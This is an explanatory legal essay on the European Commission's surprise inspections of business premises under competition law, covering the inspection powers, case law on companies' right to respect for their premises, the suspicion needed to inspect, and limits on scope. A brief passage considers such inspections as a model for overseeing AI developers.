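# Surprise inspections of business premises in European law, and whether they could be a model for inspecting AI developers

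## What a surprise inspection is and where the power comes from

A surprise inspection is an unannounced visit by officials to a firm's premises to search for and copy evidence. Lawyers and journalists usually call it a dawn raid, because the officials tend to arrive early in the morning. The best-known user of this power in the European Union is the European Commission, the EU's executive body, which enforces the EU's competition rules. Its power to inspect comes from Regulation 1/2003, a law that the member states' governments, meeting as the Council, adopted in December 2002 and that has applied since May 2004. National competition authorities also inspect firms under national law.

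### Secret agreements and the case for surprise

The competition rules themselves stand in two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 101, in the text that the European Union (2020) publishes, prohibits agreements and concerted practices between firms that may affect trade between member states and that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Fixing prices, limiting production and sharing out markets are among its examples. An agreement of this kind is void unless it brings gains in production, distribution or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts no more than it must and leaves real competition in place. Article 102 prohibits a firm that dominates a market from abusing its position, for instance by imposing unfair prices. (Regulation 1/2003 still uses the older numbers for these articles, 81 and 82.)

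A cartel, in which competitors secretly fix prices or divide up customers, is hard to prove from outside. Prices can rise together for innocent reasons, and everyone who knows of the agreement has a motive to keep quiet. Any proof is usually in the firms' own messages, diaries and meeting notes, and a letter asking for those papers gives the firms time to get rid of them. *A New Dawn for Dawn Raids?*, by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that surprise lets officials reach the records before anyone can tamper with or destroy them.

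The Commission's power to inspect without notice was unclear at first. Gale (1981), in *National Panasonic (U.K.) Ltd. v. Commission of the European Communities*, traced the dispute to Regulation 17, the 1962 law that first let Commission officials enter premises, examine and copy business records and ask for explanations on the spot. Its drafters expected the Commission to request cooperation and to issue a binding order only if the firm declined. Hans von der Groeben, then the competition commissioner, described those two stages to the European Parliament in October 1961. The Commission nevertheless went on to carry out 24 searches without prior notice, 18 of them in or around 1979, and explained the increase by saying that firms were hiding more as the law's requirements became clearer.

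On 27 June 1979, two Commission officials and one from the British competition authority arrived at National Panasonic (UK), the British distributor of the Japanese group Matsushita. They stayed about seven hours and left with copies of documents. The Commission suspected the company of stopping British dealers from exporting to Germany, where the same hi-fi equipment cost more. Panasonic sued, arguing that the Commission should have asked first and that only a very grave and urgent case could justify a search without warning. The European Court of Justice ruled against it on 26 June 1980 in *National Panasonic (U.K.) Ltd. v. Commission of the European Communities*. According to Gale, the Court reasoned that the article of Regulation 17 on written requests for information expressly laid down two steps and the article on inspections did not, so the Commission could choose whichever method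 the inquiry needed.

Gale objected that the Court had disregarded the drafters' intentions. The historical record makes this a strong criticism, but Gale also quotes Arved Deringer, one of the principal drafters, who later conceded that the text ranks neither power above the other. The Court's reading has prevailed. The word "unannounced" still does not appear in the Commission's inspection article, which provides for notifying or consulting the national competition authority beforehand but contains no rule about warning the firm.

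The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 7 December 1982* (1982) describes what the visit produced. Panasonic had no written agreements with its dealers, but its internal memoranda carried headings such as "Pirate exporting from UK to Europe", listed suspect dealers and gave instructions to keep them under surveillance. One dealer had written to apologise for exporting, and a handwritten note on Panasonic's copy of the letter indicated that Panasonic had asked for the apology. Few companies would voluntarily send such papers to a regulator. However, the case doesn't prove that surprise was necessary, because the Commission already held incriminating documents from a 1977 visit to the same dealer, and nobody knows what Panasonic would have handed over if asked.

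### The five powers and the three routes

Article 20(2) of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2002) gives inspectors these powers:

- **To enter** any premises, land and means of transport of the firm. Company cars and warehouses therefore fall under the power as much as head offices do.
- **To examine** the books and other records related to the business, whatever the medium that holds them. This phrase brings in servers and phones as well as paper.
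- **To copy** those records or take extracts from them, in any form. The list contains no general power to confiscate originals.
- **To seal** business premises, books or records for as long as the inspection requires. Regulation 17 had no such power.
- **To ask for explanations** from any representative or member of staff, on facts or documents that relate to the subject matter and purpose of the inspection, and to record the answers. Under Regulation 17 one of the Court's own advisers, Advocate General Warner, had thought that questions could concern only the books and records under examination.

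In *Hoechst* (1989, reproduced on BAILII), the Court of Justice held that Commission officials may enter the premises they choose and have staff show them the contents of any furniture they point to. The officials may not use force or search without the management's permission, which the management can also give simply by cooperating. If the firm opposes them, they may still search with the help of the national authorities, which under Regulation 1/2003 can include the police.

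The Commission has a choice of legal instrument, and the firm's position depends on which one the inspectors carry.

| | Written authorisation, Article 20(3) | Inspection decision, Article 20(4) | Decision on other premises, Article 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Places** | The firm's own premises, land and vehicles | The firm's own premises, land and vehicles | Any other place, including the homes of directors, managers and staff |
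| **May the addressee refuse?** | Yes | No | No |
| **Judge's approval beforehand?** | No | Not under the Regulation, though national law may demand it for coercive help | Yes, from a national judge |
| **Powers** | All five | All five | Enter, examine and copy only |

According to McCann FitzGerald, a firm that lets inspectors in on a simple authorisation must not then obstruct them, and it can be fined for incomplete records or misleading answers. A flat refusal to answer a question is punishable only under an inspection decision. A simple authorisation is of little use against a cartel member that wants to hide something, because the firm has a right to refuse the inspection and every reason to use it. An inspection decision is stronger but involves more formalities. The Commission must consult the national competition authority before adopting it, and must state in it the subject matter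 and purpose of the inspection, the starting date, the penalties for resistance and the right to have the EU courts review the decision. The Commission must also already hold concrete signs of an infringement.

Private homes get more protection. Under Article 21, the Commission needs a reasonable suspicion that business records that could help prove a serious violation are kept there, and it must give its reasons in the decision. A national judge must then approve the inspection, after checking that the decision is authentic and that the planned coercion is neither arbitrary nor excessive, given factors such as the seriousness of the suspected violation and the likelihood that the records are there. The judge may ask the Commission for explanations but may not demand its file or question whether the inspection is necessary. In Ireland, the approval is a District Court warrant.

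### From the knock at the door to the last day

The European Commission's *Explanatory note on Commission inspections pursuant to Article 20(4)* (2024) gives the fullest description of a visit. Inspectors hand the note to the firm at the start, according to the legal news site Mondaq, which reported on an earlier version. The team consists of Commission officials and, usually, officials from the national competition authority, who have the same powers. Forensic IT specialists routinely come too.

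The inspectors arrive at reception, show identification and the written authorisations that name them, and hand over a certified copy of the inspection decision. Signing for the copy only confirms receipt and does not imply consent. This is normally when the firm first learns of the matter. For example, the Commission's decision to inspect the German railway company Deutsche Bahn provided for notification "immediately prior to the inspection", according to the copy on the legal research site Lexploria. The inspectors will explain the procedure and the consequences of refusing, but nobody can require them to justify the decision or expand on its subject.

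The firm may call its outside lawyers, and the inspectors will wait a short time for that consultation before opening any files. They can enter, deliver the decision and choose the offices they want to work in without waiting. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, took this view in a case described in The In-House Lawyer's *It’s a new dawn, it’s a new day*. It held that the Commission should at least have been able to enter, deliver the decision and take control of the computer and telephone systems, so that nobody could destroy evidence or alert competitors. The company could have talked to its lawyer by phone.

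As soon as it receives the decision, the firm must preserve its evidence and tell its staff to do the same. Deleting a business record, even through carelessness, may count as obstruction and bring a fine. The firm also has a duty to cooperate actively. Its IT staff may have to provide administrator access, temporarily block individual user accounts or take running computers off the network. The inspectors can then search the firm's systems directly, or copy data and search the copy with their own software. The firm's representatives may watch all of this, provided they don't interfere.

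Meanwhile other inspectors may be questioning staff. They can record the answers in any form, and the firm later receives a copy. If the person who answered had no authority to speak for the firm, the Commission sets a deadline for the firm to correct or add to the answers. When inspectors seal a room or a cabinet, they make a written record, and they make another of the seal's condition when they return to remove it. The firm is responsible for keeping the seal intact in between.

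Towards the end of the inspection, the inspectors show the firm the data they have provisionally selected for the case file. The firm can object that an item is a confidential exchange with its lawyers, contains sensitive personal data such as health records, or is unrelated to the subject of the inspection. The inspectors then ask the firm to sign a list of what they are taking. They leave one copy of the final selection with the firm, take two encrypted copies away, and wipe their own search equipment so that no known technique could recover the data.

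Regulation 1/2003 sets no maximum length for a visit, and sometimes the inspectors run out of time before they have gone through everything. They may then put a copy of the unsearched data in a sealed envelope and take it to Brussels for what practitioners call a continued inspection, to which the Commission invites the firm's representatives. The Commission can also return the envelope unopened, or leave it with the firm and come back on an announced date. (A revision of the Regulation is in preparation, and the law firm Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *What's Happening In Dawn Raids Across Europe?*, expects a draft in the first half of 2027.)

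After an inspection, the Commission studies the material it has copied, which it may use only for the purpose for which it collected it. It must also hear the firm before it can find an infringement. The decision against Panasonic came almost three and a half years after the inspection.

### The courts and the two rights

Two EU courts in Luxembourg supervise the Commission's inspections. A firm's challenge to an inspection decision goes first to the General Court. The Court of Justice hears appeals from the General Court and answers questions about EU law that national courts refer to it. Deutsche Bahn took its case through both courts, and the Court of Justice gave the final judgment in *Deutsche Bahn AG and Others v Commission* (2015). Panasonic had gone straight to the Court of Justice because the General Court did not yet exist.

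The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, is not an EU body. It hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty that every EU member state has joined. Its case law influences the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg because that court draws on the Convention when it decides which fundamental rights EU law protects. Gale cites a 1974 judgment for this practice.

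Article 8 of the Convention gives everyone a right to respect for "his private and family life, his home and his correspondence". A public authority may interfere with that right only if the interference is in accordance with the law and necessary in a democratic society for one of several listed aims, which include the economic well-being of the country and the prevention of crime.

Article 7 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the same things as Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights in almost the same words, with "communications" in place of "correspondence". The Charter binds the Commission directly and sets out the conditions for limiting the right in a separate article. Neither Article 7 of the Charter nor Article 8 of the Convention mentions companies, and in *National Panasonic* the Court of Justice avoided deciding how far Article 8 covered them.

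### Why AI oversight comes into it

People concerned with the oversight of AI look at this power because they face a problem similar to the one cartels pose. An AI developer holds the records of how it trained and tested a system and of what its staff thought of the results. An authority that relies on the company's reports, or on visits by appointment, sees largely what the company has prepared for it. European competition authorities have dealt with this kind of problem for decades, against large private firms with good lawyers, and their list of inspection powers has already spread to other fields. Article 23 of the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest online platforms, repeats much of the list and adds a power to require access and explanations (Prighter, *Chapter 5 (Art. 20 - 43)*). A Commission proposal on consumer law would allow on-site inspections at which officials could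 require explanations of IT systems and algorithms (National Law Review, *The Commission’s Consumer Package*). However, cartel inspectors search for traces of past agreements, whereas an AI inspector may need to know what a system can do now, and the firm's files may not contain the answer.

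## How company offices came to be protected as private space

In *National Panasonic*, the Court of Justice avoided deciding whether the right to respect for private life and the home also protects companies. The question arose again in January 1987, when a company refused to let the inspectors in.

### Hoechst turns the inspectors away

According to the Court of Justice's *Hoechst v Commission* (1989), the European Commission suspected producers of PVC and polyethylene, two common plastics, of agreeing on prices and delivery quotas. It ordered inspections at several firms, including Hoechst, a chemicals company in Frankfurt. Hoechst turned the Commission's officials away on 20, 22 and 23 January because it considered the search unlawful. The Commission then imposed a penalty of 1,000 ECU (the accounting unit that preceded the euro) for each day of delay. The German cartel office, whose help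 the Commission had requested, asked a local court for a search warrant. The court refused on 12 February because it had seen no facts to justify the suspicion. The cartel office obtained a warrant on 31 March, and the inspection took place on 2 and 3 April, by which time Hoechst owed 55,000 ECU.

Hoechst argued before the Court of Justice that fundamental rights allow a search only if a judge has issued a warrant in advance. The Commission replied that a firm could challenge the inspection decision before the Court and ask for it to be suspended in the meantime, and that this protected firms as well as a warrant would. The history of the case gives that reply little support, because Hoechst got a ruling on suspension before the search only by refusing to let the inspectors in, at a penalty of 1,000 ECU a day.

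The Court of Justice accepted that fundamental rights limited the Commission's powers, and that these rights included the inviolability of private dwellings. It gave two reasons for not extending that right to companies. National laws differed considerably in how far they protected business premises, so the Court could find no common principle to adopt. The Court also held that Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights concerned "the development of man's personal freedom" and so could not be extended to business premises. It added that the European Court of Human Rights had no case law on the subject. Neither reason was very secure, because national laws might converge and the European Court of Human Rights had final authority to interpret the Convention.

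Companies still received some protection. Every member state required an intervention in the private activities of any person, "whether natural or legal", to have a legal basis and a justification laid down by law. (A legal person is an organisation, such as a company, that can hold its own rights and duties.) They all also protected against arbitrary or disproportionate intervention, though in different ways. The Court therefore recognised this protection as a general principle of Community law, as EU law was then called.

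Hoechst lost on every point and had to pay the whole penalty. But the Court also rejected the Commission's claim that its officials could search without involving the national authorities or respecting national procedural safeguards, calling it a misinterpretation of the law. If a firm resisted, national safeguards applied, which in Germany included the need for a warrant.

### A lawyer's office in Freiburg

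The European Court of Human Rights took the opposite view three years later in *Niemietz v. Germany* (1992), a case unrelated to cartels. In December 1985 a German judge received a fax about the trial of an employer who refused to deduct church tax from his employees' wages. The sender accused the judge of abusing his office and told him to acquit. The fax carried the name Klaus Wegner, possibly invented, and came from an anti-clerical group within a local political party in Freiburg. The party's only address was a post-office box, and some of its mail had gone to the law office of Gottfried Niemietz, who had chaired the party for some years.

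Prosecutors opened an investigation into insulting behaviour. A Munich court issued a warrant to search the law office and two homes for documents that would reveal who Wegner was. On 13 November 1986 prosecutors and police searched the office for 75 minutes. They went through four cabinets of client data and six individual files, and took nothing. Niemietz later admitted that he had put aside papers pointing to Wegner's identity and afterwards destroyed them.

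Germany argued, much as the Court of Justice had in *Hoechst*, that the Convention separates private life and the home from business life and business premises. The European Court of Human Rights quoted the *Hoechst* passage but decided the other way. It reasoned that private life includes forming relationships with other people, and that most people have their best opportunity to do so at work. Work and private life are also hard to separate, especially for someone in a profession like the law. If Article 8 excluded business activities, people who kept the two apart would lose protection that people who mixed them would keep. The equally valid French text of the Convention uses "domicile" for "home", a broader word that can include a professional person's office, and German courts already read their own constitutional guarantee that broadly. The question of "correspondence" was easier, because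 Article 8 has no adjective limiting the word to private letters.

The court could have reached the same result on narrower grounds. The European Commission of Human Rights, a Strasbourg body that examined complaints before the court did and was unrelated to the EU's Commission, had relied heavily on the confidentiality between lawyer and client. The court rejected this criterion because almost every business handles something confidential and people would always argue about where to draw the line. This mattered later because a ruling based on lawyer-client confidentiality would have been of little use to a manufacturer.

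Article 8 cases go through four questions in order, and Niemietz's case shows how they work:

1. Did the authority interfere with something that Article 8 protects? Germany said no, and lost on this point for the reasons above.
2. Was the interference "in accordance with the law"? It needs a basis in national law as the national courts interpret it. German courts had considered the search lawful, and Strasbourg saw no reason to differ.
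3. Did it pursue one of the aims that Article 8 lists? Niemietz did not dispute this. The search served the prevention of crime and the protection of the rights of others, in this case the judge's honour.
4. Was it "necessary in a democratic society"? This turns largely on whether the measure was proportionate to its aim.

Germany failed on the fourth question. The offence was more than minor, because the letter had insulted a judge and tried to put pressure on him. But the warrant covered any "documents" that revealed the author, without limitation, and German law provided no special safeguard for searching a lawyer's office, such as an independent observer. The search had intruded on professional secrecy, and the publicity could have damaged Niemietz's reputation with his clients. The court unanimously found a violation, though it awarded him no money. A judge had approved the search in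 advance, so even a search with a judge's warrant can be a violation if the warrant is too broad.

### The French road builders

Niemietz was an individual, and much of the reasoning in his case was about what work means in a person's life. The European Court of Human Rights extended the protection to companies almost ten years later, in a cartel case, *Société Colas Est and Others v. France* (2002). On 19 November 1985, French competition inspectors had raided 56 firms after a trade association complained of illegal practices by large construction companies. The authorities wanted to know how road builders were bidding for local contracts. The inspectors took several thousand documents, including evidence about contracts that were not on the investigation's list. They had no warrant and did not need one, because an ordinance of 1945 gave them unrestricted access to offices, warehouses and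 other business premises.

Three of the companies were fined a total of 14 million francs (about €2.1 million). They complained that the raids had violated their right to respect for their home. The French courts rejected this, saying that no search had taken place and the inspectors had merely exercised a right to inspect documents. The companies answered that they were under constant threat of a search because the inspectors could switch from inspecting to searching whenever they liked. They also said that the inspectors had taken employees' handwritten notes and diary pages with personal appointments, and that nobody had drawn up a complete inventory of what was taken.

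When the European Court of Human Rights extended Article 8 to companies, it described the Convention as "a living instrument" that judges must interpret in the light of present-day conditions. It had already accepted that a company could receive compensation for non-financial harm after an unfair trial procedure. It also recalled *Chappell v. the United Kingdom*, a judgment about a man's home that doubled as his company's registered office. (*Chappell* dates from March 1989, six months before *Hoechst*, so the claim in *Hoechst* that the Strasbourg court had no case law on the subject was true only on a strict reading.) The court then held that "the time has come" to say that Article 8 may, in certain circumstances, protect a company's registered office, branches and other business premises.

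This reasoning is thin for such a large step. A right to compensation after a procedural failure doesn't show that a company has a home, and the arguments about friendships at work don't obviously apply to a road builder's head office. The court may have been brief partly because France raised no real objection to the idea that a company can have a home, the point for which lawyers now cite the case. The French government argued that companies deserved weaker protection than individuals, but it accepted that the raids had interfered with the companies' right to respect for their home.

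The court applied the rest of the test in the same order as in *Niemietz*. The 1945 ordinance supplied the legal basis. Looking for evidence of rigged bidding served both the economic well-being of the country and the prevention of crime. On necessity, the court agreed that the danger of firms hiding or destroying evidence justified an operation on this scale, but it objected to the lack of safeguards in the law. The officials alone decided whether to inspect, how often, for how long and how widely. No judge had issued a warrant, and no senior police officer was present. The raids were therefore not strictly proportionate, and France had violated Article 8.

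The companies asked France to reimburse their fines. The court declined to guess what a lawful investigation would have found and awarded each company €5,000, plus costs. France had changed its law in December 1986 to require inspectors to get a judge's order before searching premises and seizing documents. The court expressly left that reform aside, so *Colas Est* doesn't establish how much of it the Convention required.

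### Luxembourg changes course

The EU's courts were slow to react to *Niemietz*. In 1999 the General Court, then called the Court of First Instance, heard two other companies, LVM and DSM, make much the same argument as Hoechst, now relying on *Niemietz*. The Commission argued that the Convention did not apply to its competition procedures at all. In a passage that *Colas Est* reproduces, the General Court saw no reason to depart from *Hoechst*. It explained that the protection in *Hoechst* rested on a general principle of Community law, so a change in the Strasbourg court's reading of Article 8 did not directly affect it.

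In *Roquette Frères*, decided in October 2002, six months after *Colas Est*, the Court of Justice expressly gave up its earlier reading of "home" and adopted Strasbourg's broad one, as the German case note *Der Fall Roquette Frères* explains.

Lawyers now argue these cases mainly under Article 7 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. *Inspections by a competition authority* (2026), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises a recent example, the judgment of 16 July 2026 in *Imagens Médicas Integradas*. The Portuguese competition authority had seized emails between employees and managers at the offices of companies under investigation, with approval from the public prosecutor but not from an investigating judge. The companies said this breached the confidentiality of their communications.

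The Court of Justice of the European Union held that such emails fall under Article 7 of the Charter even when they are purely about business. Seizing them also affects the separate Charter right to the protection of personal data. As under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the law must provide for the seizure, which must serve an objective of general interest and be proportionate. The Charter also requires that the seizure leave the essence of the right intact. That condition appeared to be met because the authority did not have unlimited access to the mailboxes and could use the data only to identify the conduct under investigation. The seizures also appeared proportionate, provided that the law strictly limits them and a court can fully review them afterwards.

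The court decided the case on "communications" and personal data, not on whether an office is a home. Most future disputes will probably concern the same things, since inspectors now come mainly for data. This also eases the old difficulty, because an email has a human sender and recipient, whoever owns the server.

### How far the weaker protection goes

A company's premises do not get the same protection as a family's house. When the European Court of Human Rights extended Article 8 to offices in *Niemietz*, it said that governments' right to interfere "might well be more far-reaching" where business premises were involved, but it did not say how much more. France relied on this statement in *Colas Est*. The court found the raids disproportionate "even supposing" that states had this wider right to interfere with companies' premises, and again did not define how far it went.

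Later judgments have given it some effect. The European Court of Human Rights gives states some leeway, called the margin of appreciation, in judging what is necessary, and the margin is wider when the target is a legal person, such as a company. Patakyová notes in *ECtHR* (2026), a commentary on the Romanian case *BRD*, that the court relied on this wider margin when it upheld an inspection of a bank. Romania's Constitutional Court had rejected the bank's challenge in 2010 on the ground that company premises do not automatically fall under the same rules as a private home, according to the *BRD* judgment (2025).

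The reservation affects the fourth question of the Article 8 test. A state still needs a law, a legitimate aim and real safeguards before it enters an office, but it may choose safeguards that would be too weak for a home. The main example is prior judicial authorisation. Under Regulation 1/2003, the Commission needs it to inspect a director's house but not the director's office. In *Delta Pekárny* (2014), the Strasbourg court accepted in principle that thorough review after an inspection can make up for the lack of a warrant at business premises. The French ordinance of 1945 also had separate rules for residential premises, but it failed even the weaker standard because it gave officials unrestricted discretion at business premises.

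Under the approach the Court of Justice of the European Union took in *Imagens Médicas*, the protection of phones and laptops depends less on the kind of building they are in than on how much of somebody's private life a search would expose. The Court said that a device an employee uses for both work and private purposes may reveal a great deal about that person's life. Where this makes the interference serious, a court or an independent administrative body must review access beforehand, even if the inspectors find the device on a company desk. Advocate General Medina, who advised the Court in the case, had reasoned similarly. According to the law firm VBB's *Dawn raids* (2025), Medina argued that competition authorities look for business information and affect individuals only incidentally, whereas a personal phone stores a vast quantity of data in one place.

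### Should a company have this right at all?

The basic objection, made in *Hoechst*, is that a company has no personal freedom to develop, no family and no home. Patakyová accepts that the law is settled but still considers the Strasbourg court's justification for covering purely business premises insufficient. The best reply concerns the state more than the company. In *Niemietz* the court described the object of Article 8 as protecting the individual against arbitrary interference by public authorities. Officials who alone decide where to search, how often and for how long have arbitrary power, whether the premises belong to a baker or a listed company. The reply is incomplete because the court wrote "the individual" and did not explain in *Colas Est* why that word should include a corporation.

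Defenders of the right can also argue that it protects people inside the company, such as the employees whose diary pages the French inspectors took. Those employees have rights of their own, but they may not know what the inspectors copied and have little reason to pay for a lawsuit about it. The company knows what was copied and has lawyers. If only individuals could sue, many unjustified searches would never reach a judge. In *BRD* no individual complained, but the court still examined the bank's complaint.

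Article 8 added to the protection that *Hoechst* already gave companies against arbitrary or disproportionate intervention. Both standards require a legal basis, a justification and proportionality, but under Article 8 the Strasbourg court interprets the exceptions narrowly and expects the state to establish the need for an intrusion convincingly. In *Colas Est*, the court also examined the legislation itself, and not just what the inspectors did. A company that loses in its national courts can take its state to Strasbourg. It cannot take the European Commission there, because the EU has not joined the Convention, so for Commission inspections the benefit of Article 8 depends on how closely the EU's judges in Luxembourg choose to follow Strasbourg.

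Enforcers worry most that the right will shield cartels. France argued that it had to raid dozens of firms at once or the evidence would be lost. This is a serious argument, because exposing a conspiracy at one firm warns the others, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted it. The court did not object to the raids being unannounced, simultaneous or aimed at so many firms, and the companies did not get their fines back. It required France to limit its inspectors' discretion, which France had already done by the time the court ruled.

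## What inspectors must suspect, state and stick to

In *Colas Est*, France lost because its officials alone decided where to search and how widely. The European Commission's inspectors have less freedom. Before it orders an inspection, the Commission must hold sufficiently serious indicia, which are concrete signs of an infringement that fall short of proof. It must state in the inspection decision what it suspects, and its inspectors may look only for material on that subject. These limits are meant to prevent fishing expeditions, in which officials search without a specific suspicion.

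### How much suspicion is enough

The European Commission may inspect a business to check the existence and scope of a situation about which it already has information, and that information must include signs serious enough for it to suspect an infringement. The EU courts usually define the test this way, as the General Court of the European Union did in *Symrise AG v European Commission* (2025), a case that a German fragrance manufacturer brought after an inspection. The court also calls this having reasonable grounds for suspicion.

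This is much less than the Commission needs to impose a fine. Judges look at all the signs together, so several weak ones can support each other. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's digest of a July 2025 judgment on the tyre manufacturer Michelin, a sign that could have an innocent explanation is enough if the Commission's reading of it is plausible. The General Court reasoned in that case that the power to inspect would be useless if the Commission first had to prove what it was trying to find out. That is hard to dispute, but "plausible" is vague, and the court did not say how likely an infringement must be.

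Most inspection decisions have historically relied on evidence from whistleblowers, according to lawyers cited in the Law Society of Ireland's *Case 'highlights shift in EU competition probes'*. In cartel cases, the whistleblower is often a cartel member that confesses under the Commission's leniency programme, which offers immunity or a lower fine in return for evidence. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that leniency applications are declining and expects the Commission to rely more on its own analysis of public information. A competitor's complaint can also be enough. Courthouse News reported that one such complaint, from 2022, led to the raids on the energy drink company Red Bull, and the General Court of the European Union upheld the inspection decision in *Red Bull and Others v Commission* (2025).

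The Commission must also collect its evidence properly. In February 2017 it inspected the French supermarket groups Casino and Intermarché, which it suspected of exchanging sensitive commercial information. Much of its evidence came from interviews with their suppliers, which officials had summarised in writing but not recorded. In 2020 the General Court accepted the interviews because it thought the duty to record began only when the Commission formally opened an investigation. It annulled only the part of the inspection decisions about exchanges of information on the groups' future commercial strategies, for which it found too little evidence.

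On 9 March 2023, the Court of Justice disagreed about the recordings. It held that the duty to record covers any interview the Commission conducts to collect information about the subject of an investigation, even before the investigation formally opens. The Commission therefore could not rely on the interviews. Without them it did not have enough evidence for either suspicion, so the Court annulled the inspection decisions entirely. The duty matters because if officials keep only their own summary, neither the firm nor a judge can check what the supplier said. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that several other companies, including Symrise, have since questioned in court whether the Commission had sufficient grounds to inspect.

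### How a court checks evidence the firm has not seen

A firm that wants to contest the grounds starts at a disadvantage, because the inspection decision doesn't have to disclose the evidence. The firm must first give the General Court some reason to doubt that the grounds were sufficient. The court must then examine them itself. It establishes what evidence the Commission had before it adopted the decision, whether that evidence was serious enough to suspect an infringement, and whether it pointed to the firm. Evidence found during the search cannot fill a gap in the earlier evidence.

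In Symrise's case, the Commission suspected the four largest fragrance manufacturers of coordinating their commercial behaviour, partly through their trade association, IFRA. Inspectors visited Symrise's headquarters in Holzminden from 7 to 9 March 2023, and Symrise sued in May. The court twice ordered the Commission to produce its evidence, in March and August 2024. The Commission handed over the documents after blacking out the parts it considered confidential, and Symrise could comment on the rest.

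The main evidence was a set of written replies from other companies, which the Commission had obtained through formal requests for information. According to these replies:

- Customers did not know what was in the fragrances they bought, so they could hardly change suppliers, and they feared retaliation if they tried.
- The four manufacturers coordinated their votes in IFRA.
- A competitor knew confidential information about the timing of Symrise's contracts.
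- In one tender, Symrise's offers were disturbingly similar to those of its competitors.

The Commission also had an "open source intelligence report", compiled by its own staff, that pointed to a possible cartel among the four.

Symrise objected that the replies naming it came from a single company, that the intelligence report did not identify its sources, and that some passages mentioned only the three other manufacturers. The General Court of the European Union found that the replies and the report supported each other, and that the Commission could keep its sources secret to protect its working methods and because the large manufacturers might retaliate against their critics. The court also took into account that the American, British and Swiss authorities were investigating the same conduct. It dismissed the case on 30 April 2025, more than two years after the inspection.

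The judgment's reasoning is weakest on corroboration. Two sources strengthen each other only if they are independent, and a report with secret sources might originate with the same unhappy company that answered the Commission's questions. Symrise could not find out whether it did. The parallel investigations also add little, since several authorities may be acting on the same information. But if the Commission had to name its informants, companies that depend on a few powerful suppliers would have good reason to stay silent, and cartels can do the most damage in those markets.

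### What the decision must state

The firm learns from the inspection decision what it must help the inspectors find. Without a clear description of the subject, it could not tell whether a request falls within its duty to cooperate, and could not prepare its defence. The table lists the requirements that the General Court applied in *Symrise* and *Michelin*.

| The decision must state | The decision may leave out |
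|---|---|
| The facts that the Commission wants to investigate, as precisely as possible | The evidence behind the suspicion, including its form, date and author |
| The market that the Commission thinks is affected | A precise definition of that market |
| The nature of the suspected restriction of competition | Its exact legal classification |
| The supposed degree of the firm's involvement | The period of the suspected infringement |
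| The inspectors' powers and the starting date | The date on which the inspection will end |

The courts apply these requirements leniently, because the Commission usually knows little at the start of an investigation. The decision against Symrise did not describe the company's supposed role. The court found it enough that the decision mentioned suspected fragrance manufacturers and IFRA's seven regular members, since Symrise knew it was one of the seven.

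Companies often object to open-ended expressions such as "inter alia" and "at least", which seem to allow inspectors to look for anything. This objection alone has rarely succeeded. They do better when they can show that the Commission had no evidence for part of what its decision covered.

The French cable manufacturer Nexans challenged its inspection decision in court after an inspection in 2009. The decision covered electric cables and associated material, "amongst others" high-voltage underwater cables and some high-voltage underground cables. Read literally, this included household wiring. In 2012 the General Court found that the Commission had reasonable grounds only for the high-voltage underwater and underground cables, and it annulled the decision for all other products. The Commission lost because its decision covered more products than its evidence did, although the news site PYMNTS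 attributes the result to insufficient detail about the product. The General Court pointed out in *Symrise* that it had called the wording in *Nexans* ambiguous but had not found a lack of clarity on that point.

Nexans also objected to the geographic scope of the inspection. The Commission had written that the suspected agreements probably had a global reach, and its inspectors examined documents about cable projects outside Europe. The Court of Justice rejected the objection in June 2014. If competitors are sharing out projects around the world, papers about a project on another continent may reveal how they divided the European ones. The Commission's inspection decision therefore did not have to limit the inspectors to projects that affected the European market.

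In 2018 the Czech state railway company, České dráhy, won the partial annulment of an inspection decision for a similar reason to Nexans. The Commission suspected it of predatory pricing (selling below cost to drive out competitors) on the line between Prague and Ostrava, but the decision also covered other routes and other kinds of conduct. The General Court upheld the decision only for predatory pricing on that line.

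### What inspectors may look for and what they may find

Once inside, the inspectors may search only for documents on the subject of the inspection decision. But the General Court has accepted that they may go through offices and files even if nothing suggests in advance that relevant information is there, according to Mondaq's *General Court clarifies the Commission's powers to carry out dawn raids*. Broad searches are useful because a cartel member is unlikely to label its price agreements clearly. In such a search, inspectors inevitably see many papers about other things, and some of these may suggest a different infringement.

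The rule for such chance finds comes from *Dow Benelux*, a 1989 judgment that arose from the same plastics investigation as *Hoechst*. The Court of Justice held that the Commission may use information from an inspection only for the purpose stated in the inspection decision. Otherwise the firm's right to know the subject of the search would mean little. But the Commission may open a new investigation to verify or supplement information it came across by accident. To use a document found this way as evidence in the new case, the Commission must obtain it again under the new investigation.

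The Commission could easily abuse this exception by ordering an inspection for one reason, sending in officials who hope to find something else, and then describing their discovery as an accident. The Court of Justice dealt with this danger in its 2015 *Deutsche Bahn* judgment.

The Commission suspected the energy subsidiary of Deutsche Bahn, the German railway group, of favouring the group's other companies when it supplied electricity for trains. The Commission's first inspection lasted from 29 to 31 March 2011. It had also received a complaint about another subsidiary, DUSS, which ran terminals where containers move between trains and lorries. The decision ordering the first inspection did not mention this complaint, but the Commission had told its inspectors about it before they entered the building (Lipman, 2015, *EU High Court Says Watchdog Overstepped In Antitrust Raid*).

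During the search, the inspectors came across documents about DUSS. On 30 March, while the first inspection was still under way, the Commission adopted a second decision that covered discrimination by DUSS. In July it adopted a third to look for more evidence about the subsidiary, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *European Commission dawn raids* (2015).

Deutsche Bahn challenged all three decisions. It argued that the Commission should have obtained a warrant and that the second and third inspections relied on information from an unlawful search. The General Court rejected all its arguments and treated the documents about DUSS as an accidental discovery.

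On 18 June 2015, the Court of Justice upheld the first inspection decision but annulled the other two. It accepted that the Commission may give its inspectors general background on the case. However, the DUSS complaint was unrelated to the suspicion about electricity, so it was not background to that inspection. Because the inspectors already knew of the complaint, they could recognise and look out for relevant papers, and the Commission could not claim to have found them by chance. By leaving the complaint out of the first decision, the Commission had also denied Deutsche Bahn the opportunity to understand the search and defend itself. Advocate General Wahl had already proposed annulment because the officials knew of the separate allegations, according to MLex's *ECJ should annul parts of decision to raid Deutsche Bahn, Wahl says* (2015).

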